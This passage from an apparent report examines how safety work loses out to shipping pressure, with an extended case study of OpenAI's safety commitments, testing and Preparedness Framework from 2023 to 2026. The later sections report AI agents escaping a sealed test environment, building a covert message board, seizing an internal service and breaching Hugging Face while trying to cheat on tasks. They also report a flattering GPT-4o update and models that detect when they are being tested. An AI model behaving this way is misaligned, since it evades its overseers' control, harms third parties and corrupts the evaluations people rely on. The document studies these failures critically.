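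Google itself treats the freeze as flexible. Google Cloud (2018) called it a "last-resort action" and suggested alternatives, including agreeing to move some working time from features to reliability. In another Google Cloud example, half of a service's requests fail for an hour and nobody knows why. The outage uses up the 30-day budget, but the engineers spend a week investigating and pause feature releases only if they still can't find the cause. This is sensible engineering, but it brings back some of the judgement the rule was supposed to remove.

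### Flaws that stay open

Automated checks have made flaws easier to find, but developers still need time to fix them. *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (2026), a systematic review, found that teams often fit code reviews, library updates and patch tests into whatever time is left after feature work, or postpone them when a release date is tight. Developers in several of the reviewed studies said people treated security as "nice to have" or a matter of compliance.

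Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter (2025), in *Challenges in Developing Secure Software*, heard much the same from 19 people at 12 German companies. Cost was the organisational problem they mentioned most often, followed by workload, weak processes and a lack of awareness. One manager said that customers never dare to say they don't need security, but that features often take priority when somebody has to choose. Another interviewee's company had no security expert at all. The sample is too small to show how common these problems are.

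The largest counts of unfixed flaws come from Veracode, which sells security testing and so benefits when the problem looks serious. Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) gives these figures:

| Vendor's measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with flaws left open for more than a year | 74% | 82% |
| Organisations with critical flaws left open for more than a year | 50% | 60% |
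| Time taken to fix half of all flaws | 252 days | 243 days |

Before this small gain in speed, fix times had risen from 171 to 252 days over five years, according to earlier Veracode figures reported in Security MEA's *Half Of Organizations Struggle With Critical Security Debt*.

Slow repair helps explain the backlog. Cyentia Institute's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), produced with Veracode from scans of 1.6 million applications, found that the median organisation fixes about 10% of its flaws each month. If a company fixes a tenth of its open flaws each month and finds 50 new ones, its backlog will level off at about 500, when it fixes as many as it finds.

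A rule that blocks merges does little about this backlog because it acts only when somebody changes the code, and researchers may discover a flaw years later in a part that nobody is working on. Two-thirds of the critical long-standing flaws in the Cyentia data were in code from outside suppliers. Andrew Harris had a similar difficulty at Microsoft.

Veracode's figures don't show how much harm the open flaws caused, since attackers never use most flaws. Its customers may also be scanning more software each year, which would increase the number of old flaws found even if their habits hadn't changed. But the academic studies, which don't depend on selling scanners, also describe security work being left until the features are finished.

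### AI-written code and the queue for review

AI tools have made writing code much faster, but people still have to check the code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers and found that successive generations of AI tools together raised the number of saved code changes by 180%, but the number of releases by only 30%.

Surveys suggest that the extra speed may make software less stable. In DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a survey by Google's research programme on software delivery, at least nine in ten respondents used AI, and 30% had little or no trust in AI-written code. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarised the result as faster delivery, often with less stability. The survey relied on self-reports, and teams that use a lot of AI may differ from other teams in other ways.

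Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, have stronger causal evidence. They used work records from hundreds of companies that adopted AI tools at different times, comparing adopters with companies that had not yet adopted. In the August version, semi-autonomous AI coding agents increased merge requests by 23%. Chen and Stratton found no clear increase in finished work, however, and identified code review as the bottleneck.

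The November update covered 655 companies and more recent months. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that after a company adopted agents, merge requests rose by 35.7% and approval time rose by 56.1%. Reviewers made more comments on each change, and bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff, a software developer, had written days earlier that most teams under this load would approve changes without really reading them, but withdrew the claim after seeing the data.

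Woodruff also cautioned that companies that pay to analyse their engineers' work may be more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are a poor guide to serious outages. Faros, an engineering analytics vendor, reached a gloomier conclusion in its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), which found lower quality at every stage after the code was written. Chen and Stratton's design better separates the effect of AI from other differences between companies, but neither source settles whether dangerous flaws are becoming more common.

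*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), a newsletter from the vendor CircleCI, reported in October that builds of customers' main code were succeeding more often after a five-year low. But work on separate, unmerged versions had grown by 40% since the first quarter, and most teams were not delivering faster.

Review is therefore holding up fairly well, but it is becoming harder to protect. Chen and Stratton's model predicts that software output will rise by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as quickly as coding. An executive who sees those two numbers will want faster reviews. Woodruff warns that a company could get them by approving more changes automatically or letting one AI model approve another's work. Approval times would then fall even though review had not improved, and the company might take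 months to discover this.

### Zoom's 90 days without new features

On 1 April 2020, Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, began a 90-day freeze on all features unrelated to privacy, safety or security. The pandemic had brought the video-calling company many new users, and strangers were breaking into their meetings. Zoom also set up a council of security chiefs and hired Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, as an adviser (Zoom, 2020).

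The freeze quickly produced more than 100 features by Zoom's own count, including stronger encryption for free and paying users, according to CRN India's *Zoom CEO Eric Yuan reinforced its commitment to privacy and security standards*. Zoom also turned on waiting rooms by default for schools and free accounts, so a host had to admit each person. This default probably helped more than many of the other features, because it protected people who never opened the settings.

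According to TechRadar's *Zoom confirms it missed this major security milestone*, Zoom had not finished its promised transparency report about requests for users' data when the 90 days ended. It resumed ordinary feature work anyway. Zoom's freeze ended on a fixed date, whereas an error budget would have kept releases frozen until the service was back within its target.

The new defaults and encryption could outlast the freeze because they were part of the product. It is much less clear whether security kept its larger share of engineers' time. In November 2020 Zoom settled with the US Federal Trade Commission, which had accused it of misleading users about its encryption. The settlement required Zoom to check software updates for security flaws before releasing them and to have outsiders assess its security programme every two years. These requirements applied whether or not Yuan stayed interested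 in security, so they are stronger evidence of a lasting change than the freeze.

The freeze also hurt Zoom less than it would have hurt most companies. People were joining in huge numbers to use the features it already had, and the main threat to that growth was losing the trust of schools and employers.

### Which AI tests can run on every version

An AI company can build a pipeline for models, but only some of its tests will fit. The timings below are rough.

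| Test | When a company could run it |
|---|---|
| Try known jailbreaks again and count how many still work | On every version, within hours |
| Ask questions about dangerous biology or hacking that have known answers | On every version, within hours |
| Give the model long tasks in a sealed-off computer and look for cheating or sabotage | On most versions, with people reading the suspicious results |
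| Have skilled testers search for new jailbreaks | Before a major release, over days or weeks |
| Test whether novices do better at laboratory work with the model's help | Occasionally, over weeks or months |

Companies can check a change to a classifier or to a model's standing instructions much as they check ordinary code. But further training can alter the model's behaviour in areas the engineers never meant to change, so an expert trial of last month's version may be weak evidence about today's.

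Models also give different answers to the same question, so passing a test once is weak evidence that a model is safe. If a model does nothing harmful in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its true rate of harmful behaviour is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean trials. Automated tests can run that many, which a team of biologists could not do by hand. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of request in the test.

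Repeated testing can also make a test less reliable. Changing code until a scanner reports no problems usually removes a flaw, but adjusting a model until it passes a test may teach it little beyond how to handle those particular questions. Companies can reduce this risk by withholding some tests from the people who train the model.

A company could still use the quick tests to decide when to run the slow ones. For example, it might agree to repeat its expert biology trial whenever a model's score on the automated questions rises by five points. This trigger is agreed in advance, like the capability thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy. As with an error budget, executives can evade it by loosening the limit when a launch is close, in this case by raising it from five points to ten.

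### Why there is no error budget for catastrophe

A website can fail for 43 minutes a month without doing lasting damage, and its managers can learn from each failure before the next one. A company cannot use this approach to manage the risk of a model helping to cause an epidemic, because the first failure might kill thousands of people and stopping feature releases afterwards would not undo the harm.

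The budget would also be nearly impossible to check. Suppose a company decided to accept a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per launch. By the same arithmetic as before, it would need about 3,000 launches without a catastrophe to be 95% confident it was meeting that target, and every new model would differ from those before it. Aircraft designers work to a target of roughly one catastrophic failure of a system per billion flight hours. They calculate whether a design meets it largely from the measured failure rates of its parts and how those parts are connected. Nobody can yet calculate a model's chance of catastrophic behaviour this way.

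People would also disagree about who had the right to set the figure. A product manager can accept some downtime for a service, and unhappy customers can leave. But an epidemic could kill many people who never used the model or agreed to any risk.

An AI company could instead set a budget for warning signs, such as serious jailbreaks or cases in which a model evades its monitors, which happen often enough to be counted. But a budget treats a certain number of failures as normal, as NASA did with damaged seals before it lost *Challenger*. The company could set the budget at zero and halt launches after every serious warning sign until somebody had explained it. Staff would then have a strong reason not to report warning signs, because a report would stop everyone's launch.

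## OpenAI, 2023 to mid-2026: promised resources, shorter tests and a changing framework

Between 2023 and mid-2026, OpenAI tried most of the arrangements that other industries have used to protect safety work. It promised its safety researchers a reserved budget, had an internal board review new models, and published a list of dangerous capabilities that would require added safeguards. Meanwhile, it grew from a research lab into the owner of ChatGPT, a hugely popular product that rivals were trying to beat.

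### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI promised that, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had obtained so far would go to the problem. Leike wrote at the time that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

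The promise was looser than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the company's total as OpenAI bought more. OpenAI also expected "many teams to contribute" to the work, which left the Superalignment team without a clear claim to all of the promised computing power.

The company did not say when the computing power would arrive, either. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quoted a source who said the team never learned which of several readings was right. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, the readings would have given the team roughly this much:

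| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |

Kahn's six sources agreed that the team never got close to 20%. A later investigation by *The New Yorker* put its share at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. If most of the computing power was due in the final year, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team in May 2024. But such a promise is of little use to a team that needs computing power in the first year, because nobody can show that it has been broken until three years have passed.

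In practice the team had to compete for chips like any other, which a reserved budget is supposed to prevent. It got its share from the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between reassessments. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

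The team also depended heavily on Sutskever. In November 2023 he and other board members voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments about computing power. Five thought the shortage got worse after the firing, while one said the team had been short from the start. Both accounts could be true, since a vague promise would have needed a powerful sponsor from the beginning.

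Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for "quite some time", according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 members within the company.

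Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and argued that the focus should be on testing models under development rather than theorizing about future ones. Many researchers would defend that approach. It could justify moving the promised computing power to other safety work, but OpenAI does not seem to have published figures showing that it did.

### Agreements that kept former staff quiet

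Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, partly because they feared losing their shares in the company. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign an agreement with a clause against criticising the company. If they broke the agreement, or even acknowledged that the clause existed, OpenAI could take back shares they had already earned. People who refused to sign were told they would lose their shares too.

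After the news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, Altman said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and would change its paperwork. But the threat alone could have kept former staff quiet, so their lack of public complaints before May 2024 is poor evidence that they had nothing to complain about. Lawmakers have since given some AI whistleblowers legal protection.

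### Going round the release gate

OpenAI's check on releases was the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed new models before launch. Much of the public evidence about it comes from a trial in spring 2026. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a competitor, had sued the company, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026).

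Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that Microsoft had used GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed the model. She thought the launch posed little danger but set a bad precedent. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the launch in India was one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's directors to fire Altman.

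In a video deposition quoted by TechYes, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered, "No." She had checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's, and she made sure that the board reviewed the model anyway, according to AI Directory. The review took place only because a senior executive checked what Altman had told her.

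Musk's lawyer went further and alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. Piedmont Exedra reported that the lawyer asked an expert on nonprofit organisations about this, and the expert said no board could accept such conduct. That opinion assumed the allegation was true. If the lawyer meant the model Murati described, her testimony contradicts the allegation.

The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). SecurityWeek reported that the judge had told the lawyers the trial was not about the safety risks of AI, so the verdict does not settle whether OpenAI followed its own safety procedures. Musk had a commercial interest in damaging OpenAI, and Murati now runs a rival company. But Murati was describing a specific conversation under oath, and she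 called her criticism of Altman "completely management related", which suggests she was not trying to create a safety scandal.

The nonprofit's directors had more power than the Deployment Safety Board, since they could dismiss the chief executive. But they relied on him for information. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, testified, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." When the directors fired him, a staff revolt reversed the decision within days. Even Campbell signed the letter asking for his return. According to Sarkari Forms, she told the jury she feared that OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

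In 2024 the new board of directors set up a Safety and Security Committee. Altman was one of its first members, but his departure that September made it more independent. Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, the committee can review launch decisions and demand reports from management, and the full board can reverse a decision. On paper this goes further than NASA's arrangement, in which the head of the agency had the final say in disputes. There seems to be no public case before July 2026 of the board using this power to stop a launch. The committee also gets much of its information from the managers it oversees, so the problem McCauley described could return.

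### GPT-4o and the model that flattered its users

In May 2024 OpenAI squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, into about a week. The company sent invitations to the launch party before the safety team had run its tests, according to Windows Central. The party could still have been postponed, but the testers would have known that everyone hoped the model would pass. "We basically failed at the process," one source said. OpenAI denied cutting corners, though it admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

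A year later OpenAI updated GPT-4o and had to withdraw the update within days. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the update passed review.

The update did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions, seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before launch, said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more worried about tone and style than flattery. Staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, but none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the experts' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

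The favourable data was misleading because the fault itself could improve the score. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the A/B test also looked at ratings of this kind, and people often like being agreed with. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, effort shifts to whatever the company measures, and here training shifted the AI's behaviour in much the same way.

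The testers also had no formal way to stop the launch. OpenAI's blocking tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while its tests for problems such as deception were mainly used to track progress over time. After the failure, the company promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the usage figures looked good. If OpenAI keeps this promise, testers with concerns will have much more influence. Outsiders can't easily check whether it does, because a company has little reason to announce the launches it holds back.

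OpenAI fixed the mistake quickly. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours, but it could not undo the effects of advice people had already followed.

### From six months of testing to a few days

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety tests. Eight people, a mix of OpenAI staff and outside testers, said they now had "just days", according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI had given them six months for GPT-4. Some testers got less than a week, and one called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

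A person familiar with the GPT-4 tests told the newspaper that testers had discovered some dangerous capabilities only after two months, which makes the cut more worrying. To find them in a week, the testers would have had to work more than eight times as fast.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI's reply is partly convincing, because GPT-4's testers had to invent many of their methods, while later teams could rerun existing tests on each new model. Testers could therefore do more in six months in 2025 than in six months in 2022.

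But some of the complaints were not about repetitive work that could be automated. OpenAI had said it would give models extra training on dangerous subjects to find out how much the models could help a determined attacker. According to the *Financial Times*, it had done this only with older, less capable models. Former staff also objected that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", earlier versions of a model that was still changing. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released.

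METR, the outside evaluator that later tested Anthropic's models, also had little time with OpenAI's o3. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR said it tested the model in "a relatively short time" with only simple supporting software, and that it expected more effort to produce higher scores.

Outside testers were still complaining about limited time and access in July 2026, just after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a safety test. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers of leading companies' models said they got days instead of weeks for testing. They often had to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on requests.

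A daily limit on requests can matter more than the length of the testing period. Suppose a company allows 10,000 requests a day, and a tester needs 30,000 trials without misbehavior to show that a model misbehaves less than once in 10,000 attempts. A tester with the whole allowance needs three days. If five testers share it equally, each needs 15 days. One week alone would be more useful than two weeks of sharing, even though the shorter period would look worse in press coverage.

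More testing time doesn't solve every problem, either. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and detect when they are being tested. A short test that a model doesn't recognise may therefore reveal more than a much longer one that it does. Good tests are also becoming expensive. Chris Canal, who runs a testing company, was asked to build a harder test of hacking skill using unpublished software flaws. Each flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have to bid against hostile governments.

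Chan thought many of these difficulties arose because testers depended on the companies. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. A tester who complains about a short deadline may not get access to the next model. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, objected that a dangerous model could do harm during training or internal tests, so a longer wait before the public launch might not prevent it.

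The number of days is still a useful warning, especially when the same testers say they had less time to do the same work. Readers would learn more if companies also published which version the testers had, how many requests they could make, how many hours they worked, and which planned tests they dropped.

### Two thresholds

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The second version followed on 15 April 2025, four days after the news about shorter tests. It covers dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In each of three areas it sets two capability levels:

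| Area | "High" capability | "Critical" capability |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps someone with basic technical training create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful flaws | Finds and exploits serious flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack |
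| AI research | Is worth a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant for every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

At the High level, OpenAI must protect the model from theft, and in biology and cybersecurity it must also have adequate safeguards against misuse before releasing it. At the Critical level, OpenAI must stop developing the model until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. This commitment is stronger than delaying a launch because it applies even if OpenAI never intends to sell the model.

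The process starts with automated tests. Each has a score, agreed in advance, that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group reads the results and can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or expert attacks on the safeguards. If the scores are low, it can decide that no more work is necessary. That makes frequent launches possible, but a weak automated test can lead the group to skip the expert test that would have revealed the weakness.

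When a model reaches the agreed score, the group still uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether it has really crossed a threshold, so the score does not automatically stop anything. Some judgment is unavoidable because no score directly measures the danger of a biological attack. But it leaves more room for argument than an error budget, where everybody can see when the allowed minutes of downtime have run out.

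The first model assessed under the new version was o3, which METR had tested in a hurry. According to OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decided that o3 did not reach the High level in any area. A few months later, OpenAI took the precaution of treating a new product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology and launched it with extra safeguards. The framework therefore changed what OpenAI released, though this is better evidence that it led the company to add protections than that it could stop a launch.

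OpenAI can also change the thresholds before they restrict it. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the rules before it had one. By August 2026, when an unreleased model may have reached that level in cybersecurity, the company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Revising rules as people learn more is sensible, but the leaders whom the rules are supposed to restrain make the final decision, and the Safety Advisory Group can only recommend changes.

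OpenAI had already removed persuasion from the framework's list of dangers in 2025. It said persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and would be handled through other policies, such as limits on political campaigning. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, pointing out that the first version had defined a Critical level for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Persuasion is probably harder to test for than the ability to find software flaws, but that is a reason to improve the test, and OpenAI could have kept persuasion among the dangers it was still researching.

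### The exception for a careless rival

The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to change its safeguards if another company releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, and it must announce any adjustment publicly. The adjustment must also not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain stronger than the other company's.

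The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards do less good once attackers can use an unprotected model instead. If OpenAI kept them, it would still block legitimate biologists and lose customers, possibly to the company that released the unprotected model. A rival would also gain less from skimping on safeguards if it knew that OpenAI could respond. And if OpenAI would weaken its safeguards under enough pressure anyway, it is better for the public to know the conditions in advance. GovAI later made a similar argument about honesty when Anthropic revised its policy.

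Critics saw the clause as an invitation to lower standards. Fortune (2025) reported objections to it, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI. OpenAI's condition requires its safeguards to stay stronger than the rival's, but they could still fall almost to the rival's level. If several companies adopted the clause, the least careful one would influence the standards of all the others.

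How much danger OpenAI would add by weakening its safeguards depends on whether attackers who fail against a rival's safeguards could get past OpenAI's. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rival stops half of all attackers, OpenAI stops 99%, and every attacker tries both models. OpenAI then cuts its own protection to 60%, which is still more than its rival's. If anyone who can beat OpenAI's safeguards can also beat the rival's, half of the attackers succeed both before and after the cut. But if the two companies' safeguards have unrelated weaknesses, the cut raises the share who succeed from 50.5% to 70%, which makes the world much more dangerous.

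OpenAI's models may also be more capable than the rival's, so an attacker who gets past their safeguards could do more damage. The company would have to estimate all this itself while losing customers to a competitor. An outside body would be better placed to decide whether the overall risk had stayed the same.

There seems to be no public case of OpenAI using the clause before July 2026. However, a rival's behaviour can influence its decisions without the clause, because the Safety Advisory Group already considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. The public announcement requirement applies to formal adjustments, so the group might accept somewhat weaker protection in an ordinary review without anyone outside the company noticing.

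### Who the safety staff answered to

The Safety Advisory Group lacks independence from OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership chooses the group's chair and appoints its members for one-year terms, so a member who keeps objecting may not be reappointed. Leadership also has the final say on launches and decides how much money and staff the safeguards get. It can act without hearing from the group, which the framework says cannot "filibuster" a launch.

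The framework provides some protection against the group being quietly overridden. OpenAI must document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, except for highly sensitive information. Microsoft's written reports on disputes with security advisers were similar, but they also went to an executive outside the product's business. At OpenAI, a disagreement goes to the person responsible for the whole company unless the board steps in.

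The people and teams beneath that structure changed often. Fortune (2024) reported that eight more researchers, including co-founder John Schulman, had left by August 2024. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on whether it and the world were ready for highly capable AI, left that October and said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready. OpenAI also closed the AGI Readiness team, where Campbell worked. According to Sarkari Forms' account of her testimony, about half the team left the company instead of taking other jobs there.

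A team's work can continue after the team is closed. Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI folded Superalignment into its wider research. Researchers who sit with the people building a model may find it easier to influence its design. Departures are also hard to interpret, because the researchers who left could get excellent offers from competitors. But scattering the Superalignment staff among other teams made it much harder to check what had happened to the promised 20%. Microsoft similarly made its security staff less visible when it broke up the Trustworthy Computing group.

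The preparedness work also changed leaders. Aleksander Madry, its first head, moved to other research in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the role by mid-2025. OpenAI advertised for a new head in December 2025 and hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. Altman said the appointment would help him "sleep better tonight". Scandinaro had been in the job for five months when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

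## OpenAI from July 2026: a security breach, halted training and a cancelled release

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack software. Agents are models that work through a long task without a person guiding each step. Some of them got out of their sealed-off test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, while looking for ways to cheat on the tests. About 700 agents took part, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

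OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Its staff had already seen several smaller warnings.

### What OpenAI's staff knew, and when

The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report OpenAI published with it in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
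| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a hacking test, and the on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
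| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face and informs the company |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its part |

The leaders who handled the 5 July incident knew that agents had taken over a service, and they closed the routes the agents had used. They did not know about the message board, although one team had seen it in May and other staff had come across it on 27 June. Their repairs happened to wipe the board, but agents built a new one the day after the tests resumed.

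The decision on 27 June is harder to excuse than the failure to pass on the May sighting. By then, staff had linked the strange activity to a particular test and could have stopped the test, though they would have lost some results. That would have given OpenAI two weeks to work out what was happening before the agents reached Hugging Face. The on-call staff had to judge how serious the activity was, probably without knowing what the other team had seen. If OpenAI had already required staff to stop any test in which a model got round its network controls, they would not have needed to understand the message board before acting.

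Hugging Face announced the break-in three days before OpenAI's own alarm. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised its models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Microsoft had also learned of its 2023 email intrusion from a victim.

OpenAI already used automated monitors to read models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most of its staff's work with coding agents, but it did not run them on these tests. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

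The testers wanted to measure how well the model could hack, and a classifier that blocks hacking requests would have hidden that, so there was a good reason to switch off some safeguards. But OpenAI could have used a monitor that only alerts people without lowering the scores much, if at all. The testers relied on the sealed-off environment to contain the model. Rasmussen described how people take less care with one layer of protection when they trust another, and something similar may have happened here.

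The tests also needed attention. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with impossible tasks rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods. A team with more time might have removed the broken tasks, although METR noted that impossible tasks are not always easy to identify. Testers also need some tasks that today's models fail in order to measure improvement.

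### Was pressure to ship a cause?

OpenAI staff told WIRED about pressure to ship, which could have contributed in at least two ways. People rushing to finish a product have less time to follow up an odd observation, and a company that needs test results before it can choose a model's safeguards has a reason to restart the tests quickly.

But the documented failure was that people in different parts of the company each knew something important and did not combine what they knew. Deadlines make that more likely, though it also happens in organisations with plenty of time. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, and the work that resumed on 7 July was itself safety testing, so this was not a simple case of a product manager overruling a safety team.

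In its August summary, OpenAI blamed habits the models had picked up in training, missing safeguards, and weaknesses in how staff escalated early warnings. It described the first two in far more detail than the third, and did not discuss pressure to ship. In the technical report, OpenAI said it was concentrating on technical lessons and separately reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and testing. That review is more likely to show whether deadlines contributed, if OpenAI looks into the question and publishes what it finds.

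The outside investigators could not answer it either, because OpenAI had limited what they could study. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says they covered 7 to 13 July. METR says OpenAI set the dates as 26 June to 13 July, but that nearly all the records it read were from 7 July or later. The May sighting fell outside both periods. OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were also out of scope, and the seven questions the investigators had to answer were about the agents' behaviour.

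The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI rather than the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice when they raised questions or found gaps in the data. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand complete records of agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also acknowledged that it had considered whether a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected some of its editing decisions. Lawrence Chan's remark that testers have to stay on good terms with companies applies to investigators too.

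METR's report is good evidence about what the agents did, but it can't explain why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue. Investigators of the *Columbia* shuttle accident, by contrast, examined NASA's budgets, schedules and reporting lines as well as the foam strike. METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents before its report came out, according to The Decoder.

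### Two pauses in training

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and moved staff to security, safety and alignment.

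OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the pause: the break-in, and early evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing to release, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. At that level, the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The pause was therefore the first serious test of the framework's strongest trigger, but the break-in makes it hard to tell whether the trigger alone would have led to a pause, or whether OpenAI would have paused without it.

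At the time, OpenAI also considered its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

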